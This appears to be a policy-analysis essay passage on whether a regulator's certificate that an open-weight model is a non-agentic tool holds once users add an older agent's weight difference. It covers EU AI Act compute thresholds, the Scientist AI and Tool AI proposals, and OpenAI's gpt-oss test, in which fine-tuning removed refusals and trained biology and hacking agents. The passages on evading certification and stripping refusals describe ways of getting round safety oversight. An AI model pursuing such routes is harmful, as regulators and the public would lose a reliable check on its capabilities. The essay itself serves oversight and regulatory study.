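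Recovery from errors also depends on the scaffolding. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion weights and found that the same error text led to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. Llama models often gave up when the scaffolding removed the failed call from the history. Presenting errors in a new user turn, with the failed call still visible, raised success on one benchmark by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It gave no measurable gain on 24 other tasks, some of which involved silent data corruption. A new release often expects a different conversation format, so a distilled agent could lose some of its ability to recover even if the training worked. Better scaffolding might restore it.

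These agent studies mostly use a large teacher and a smaller student. When an agent is reused on a new release, the teacher would often be the older, weaker model. The Trans-LoRA students outscored their teachers on short tasks, but Heirloom's students also learned their teacher's errors, and an agent's errors could include giving up early or calling the wrong tool. Training only on runs that passed a final check would remove many of these errors. It would also require running the old agent on enough tasks to collect those runs, then training again for every generation.

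## What a safety certificate for a release covers once old agent training is added

When a regulator approves a release as a tool, it tests the weights the developer submits. Once those weights are public, anyone can add an older agent's weight difference to them and run a model that the regulator never tested. How much this undermines the approval depends partly on the law and on how cheaply people could train a new agent instead.

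### Proposals to allow tools and restrict agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that answers questions without pursuing goals. One part generates theories to explain observations, and the other returns the probability that a possible answer to a question is right.

They describe agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions available to the system, and goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances.

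By this definition, a language model that has only been pretrained isn't goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues note that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback usually change that, and that scaffolding can direct even an untuned model towards a goal. With an open-weight release, the user chooses the scaffolding and therefore the affordances. If an old agent's weight difference supplied the goal-directedness, the new release would only need to supply the intelligence.

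The researchers acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. Their technical remedy is a second copy of the system that blocks any answer too likely to cause harm. Someone other than the user has to run that copy, so the remedy suits a hosted service better than downloadable weights. They also call for legislation and international treaties, because they don't think technical measures are enough.

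The long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train it from scratch with a new objective, so existing weight differences probably wouldn't work on it. The short-term plan is to fine-tune a frontier model as a guardrail for other AI systems. That guardrail could share a base model with ordinary agents. If its weights became public, those agents' weight differences would at least have the right shape to be added to them.

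*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised 2025) argues for a similar division. The essay's website defines artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. It recommends building "Tool AI" instead, and not combining the three properties until developers can guarantee that the result is secure.

One proposed measure is government oversight of computing power. In an example on Keep The Future Human, the United States would license large training runs and limit models to 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ per second for running. Such a limit restricts how capable a model can become, but it applies equally to tools and agents. Adding a weight difference takes so few operations that it would barely change the total.

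No authority seems to certify open-weight releases as non-agentic. The European Union does not, and its AI Act classifies models by how general and capable they are, not by whether they act as agents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It is less certain that the United States, Britain and China have no such certificate, but none is widely known.

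### What a test of the released weights leaves out

Suppose a regulator tests a new release on a set of long tasks with standard tools, and certifies the model as a tool because it fails nearly all of them. The certificate covers only the weights the regulator tested. Users can add any compatible weight difference they can download, at any strength, and some of the resulting models might complete the tasks.

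Ordinary fine-tuning creates the same problem, but it takes time, data and skill. An old weight difference already exists on the day of the release, so someone could add it within minutes. The regulator could also test that combination before approving the release, which it can't do with an agent nobody has trained yet.

In theory, the developer could instead calculate in advance a limit on how much any fine-tuning might change the model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They know of no technique for calculating such limits and doubt that one will exist soon.

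Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a modified model counts as a new model, but don't propose a threshold for either. One is to test both versions and compare their capabilities or their answers to individual questions. The other is to estimate the change from measures that are easier to obtain, such as the amount of compute or data used. Testing would detect an agent made by adding a weight difference if the tests included agent tasks. Measuring compute or data would not, because the addition uses no data and almost no compute.

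### The EU's one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes legally responsible for the result as its "provider" only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

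The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will cross this threshold only in "exceptional circumstances". The Commission wants to let companies adapt models without taking on all the duties of the original developer. It also expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary training, but it doesn't help when a modifier adds a weight difference that someone else has already produced.

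The calculation is simple for a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, about the scale of Llama 3.1 8B. The Commission estimates the training compute of a model like this as six operations per weight per token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Adding a weight difference takes one multiplication by the scaling coefficient and one addition for each weight:

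2 × (8 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations

The threshold is therefore 15 trillion times the compute needed for the addition. This is the same as the number of training tokens, and the model's size makes no difference. With P weights and D tokens,

(6PD / 3) / 2P = D

So no realistic model is small enough for the addition alone to reach the threshold.

The compute criterion is only an indicator. If adding a weight difference turned a chat model into a capable agent, the Commission could argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, however little compute the change used. The guidelines aren't legally binding and call for case-by-case assessment. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the FAQ describes the threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a modifier could reasonably expect to stay below it.

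### Whether the donor's training counts

The result could be quite different if the Commission also counted the compute used to train the donor. The table shows three ways of counting for the same 8-billion-weight recipient. It assumes the donor is the same size, had the same amount of pretraining, and received 10,000 hours of agent training on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

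| Compute counted | Operations | Share of the recipient's training |
|---|---|---|
| The addition only | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | practically zero |
| The donor's agent training as well | 1.8 × 10²² | 2.5% |
| The donor's pretraining as well | 7.4 × 10²³ | 102% |

Only the last method would make the person who added the difference a provider. It is also the hardest to justify, because the subtraction removes the donor's base weights, although the agent training could not have produced that difference without them.

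The guidelines don't settle whether the compute used to train the donor counts toward this model. For models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the European Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If such a model is made by merging weights, that includes the compute used to train those weights. For other models, including this one, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The donor's updates were made in a different model, so the compute used for them probably doesn't count, even though adding the weight difference copies those updates into this model.

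With distillation, a developer working out whether a model has systemic risk doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model, but does count the compute used to generate private training data. Two developers could therefore give a new model the same old agent's skills, one by adding weights and the other by distillation, and arrive at different compute totals.

The threshold, a third of the recipient's training compute, is about 135,000 H100-hours at the same chip speed, or $270,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, so the real cost would probably be higher. A company that used that much compute to train an agent from the 8-billion-weight model would become a provider if it put the agent on the EU market. Oddly, someone who later added the resulting weight difference to the next release probably would not.

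Even if the modifier became a provider, the Act would not require a safety test in this case. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier would mostly have to document the modification and its training data and have a copyright policy. Releasing the result under an open-source licence would remove some of those duties. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks, and the 8-billion-weight model used about one-fourteenth of the training compute at which the Act presumes such risk.

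The Commission's definition of a model also fits poorly with certifying each release. It treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, including later versions. If that model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing it throughout its life. A certificate could similarly require a new assessment whenever someone publishes an agent derived from the same pretraining run. The regulator would then review the most likely donors, since transfer generally works best between closely related models.

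Other parts of the Act apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, says a change of purpose can move a system into a higher risk category and trigger new duties. A company that added agent training to a certified tool and used it for a high-risk purpose could therefore face obligations regardless of how much compute the training used. But CERRE adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. Rules for companies that sell or use such systems would also do little about an anonymous person who had downloaded the weights.

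### Testing a release after deliberate fine-tuning

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model to see how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this test and criticise earlier safety tests for covering only the version the developer released.

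They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra post-training. OpenAI used its own best reinforcement learning methods for three purposes:

1. To remove refusals, it rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of general ability.
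2. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and added specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find.
3. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to work in a terminal on hacking competition problems.

The second and third are forms of agentic fine-tuning, so the method could be adapted to test a certificate for tools. OpenAI compared the resulting models with o3, its closed model, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were less capable than o3 overall, and on biology tests they roughly matched or slightly exceeded the best open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

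The results don't apply directly to a model certified as a tool. gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, including training to use a browser, so Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from more reinforcement learning. A model with no agent training might change far more. They also compared their fine-tuned model with other open-weight models they hadn't fine-tuned, and so underestimated what those models could do.

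The paper doesn't test old weight differences. A regulator could test them by collecting public agents and adapters for earlier versions of the model, adding each one to the new release, and rerunning the same long tasks. Making the combinations would cost almost nothing, so most of the expense would be running the tasks. The regulator would also need to train some combinations further, because the OLMo experiments showed that a poor first score is weak evidence of safety.

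Fine-tuning the release directly doesn't always make these extra tests unnecessary, because the donor's training may have cost far more than the regulator can spend, and so may work better than training designed for the new model. Meta's post-training, which a small team added to its Basque model, is an example of such expensive training. A regulator with a few million dollars to spend on fine-tuning could underestimate the effect of adding a weight difference taken from a leading developer's agent.

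Even a thorough test would miss the weight differences from private agents and from agents released later. An accurate certificate would therefore give its date, the weight differences tested and the fine-tuning budget. It could certify that the release did not become a capable agent under those conditions, which is more useful than certifying that the release is not an agent.

### What developers could change

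A developer could make old weight differences harder to reuse, but each option also affects people who have nothing to do with agents.

Changing the architecture or vocabulary prevents plain addition, as it did between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. But it breaks every other adapter made for the old model, and it wouldn't stop someone from distilling the old agent into the new model. Developers change architectures for their own reasons, and a regulator could take advantage of those changes, but requiring one for every release would be expensive.

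Withholding the pretrained checkpoint and publishing only a post-trained chat model would have a smaller effect. Outsiders couldn't compute the weight difference between the two, but they could still add an older agent's weight difference to the chat model, although it might work less well. Existing adapters and earlier checkpoints would also remain available. The teams that adapted Llama and Qwen to Basque and Cantonese would lose their usual method, and researchers who study what post-training does to a model would lose the checkpoint they start from.

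A licence could forbid modification, but people would still be able to modify the model. In the EU, the developer would also lose the exemptions for open-source models, because the European Commission requires an open-source licence to let anyone modify the model freely. The Commission does accept narrow terms that restrict use where there is a significant risk to public safety. These might include a ban on autonomous use in a power grid, for example, but probably not a ban on all agent training.

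The only dependable option is to keep the weights private and offer the model through a service, so that the developer controls every modification and can test each one. Users then lose the main benefits of open weights, such as running the model on private data without sending it to another company and continuing to use it after the developer withdraws it.

### How much transfer adds to the risk

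Transfer is worth taking seriously because it could make every certificate short-lived. People with no training data, practice environments or experience with reinforcement learning might be able to turn each new release into an agent on the day it comes out.

The opposing argument is that fresh agent training is already affordable, so a certificate based on the released weights would fail even if transfer were impossible. The available cost figures give this some support. At $2 per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning for the two Cantonese models cost roughly $900 and $2,500, and the adapters trained on a coding agent's successful steps cost up to about $20 each.

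None of these figures is the current price of training a capable agent for long tasks. The Cantonese training didn't teach tool use, and the coding adapters didn't improve on the original model. The seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss study is an assumption about an attacker, not a measured cost, and it applies to a much larger model. GPU rental prices also exclude the cost of staff and of the environments the model trains in. A reasonable guess for a small or medium-sized model is between thousands of dollars and a few hundred thousand, which is cheap for a company or a government but too expensive for most individuals.

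Transfer would make the most difference to people who can't afford training or don't know how to do it. But it's easier for them to run the old agent as it is, so transfer helps them only if it produces a better agent. In the Llama 3 experiments, it usually didn't.

Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss in a similar way, by how much it would add to what people could already do with other models. By that standard, a transferred agent matters if it is clearly more capable than any agent people can already download. This is most likely when the new base is much stronger than the old one, but large improvements often come with changes that make transfer fail. An agent might still benefit from a new base in ways that short benchmarks don't show.

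On present evidence, fresh training is a greater threat than transfer to a certificate for tools. Researchers have repeatedly used fresh training to produce agents, but nobody has published a successful transfer of a long-task agent to a newer release. That could change quickly, because trying a transfer takes little compute. Adding known weight differences to a release is also one of the easiest tests a regulator could run, so there is little reason to leave it out while the evidence is unsettled.
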